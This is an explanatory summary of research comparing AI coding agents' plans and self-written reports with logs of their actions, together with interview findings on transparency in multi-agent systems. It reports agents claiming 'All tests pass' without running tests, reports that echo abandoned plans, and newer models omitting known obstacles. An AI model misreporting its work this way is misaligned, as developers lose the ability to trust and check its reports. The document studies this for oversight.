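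*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compared such plans and reports with logs of what agents did. The logs cover 355,942 actions from 5,851 sessions with real developers. Software, not the agent, records each action as it happens. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the session's actions. A language model's attempts to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone scored an average of 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

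The 9.4% figure mostly reflects how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, each of which the researchers could match to at most one action. Even if all four matched different actions, such a report would cover only 7% of the session. A useful summary has to leave most actions out, so which actions it includes matters more than how many.

About a third of the claims concerned results, such as "All tests pass." In that example, according to the log, the agent searched through test files but never ran a test. The researchers could not establish how common unsupported claims are, because the language model they used to check claims agreed poorly with a human coder. Of 99 claims, the model classified 67% as supported by the log, and the human 36%. The researchers also chose those 99 claims to represent each of the model's verdicts, so 36%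 is not an estimate for reports in general.

To compare plans with actions, the researchers calculated

divergence = 1 − (planned steps that appear in the log in the planned order ÷ all planned steps).

If an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test, but never runs the test, the divergence is one-third. The average divergence was 0.36. Abandoning a plan is not necessarily a fault, since an agent may learn something after it starts. Divergence did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code.

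When agents followed their plans, their reports tended to match the log more closely than the plan. The further they departed from the plan, the more their reports resembled the plan rather than the work they had done. A developer who checks a report against the plan may therefore find that the two agree in the very sessions where the work departed from the plan. The evidence covers only coding agents, and 83% of the sessions used one program. Each report contained only about four claims, so the comparison is coarse.

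Newer models do not necessarily report their work more fully. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Such an omission matters more than a missing file name because it hides the part of the job that most needs attention.

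Systems with several agents produce more text and make mistakes harder to trace. One agent's message is often another's input, so it can be integral to what the system does, while a summary for the user is supplemental. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people who had built such systems at one large technology company, eight of them in technical jobs. The interviewees disagreed about what transparency should provide. Some wanted clear statements of what a system cannot do, particularly for non-technical users. One thought it was too early to offer users broad transparency and wanted developers to see the inner workings first. Another suggested detailed records for developers and summaries for everyone else.

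One participant wanted audit logs that would let both developers and users follow the agents' communication step by step. Logs avoid the weakness of a report that the agent writes itself. But *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) in which participants found basic action logs cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.
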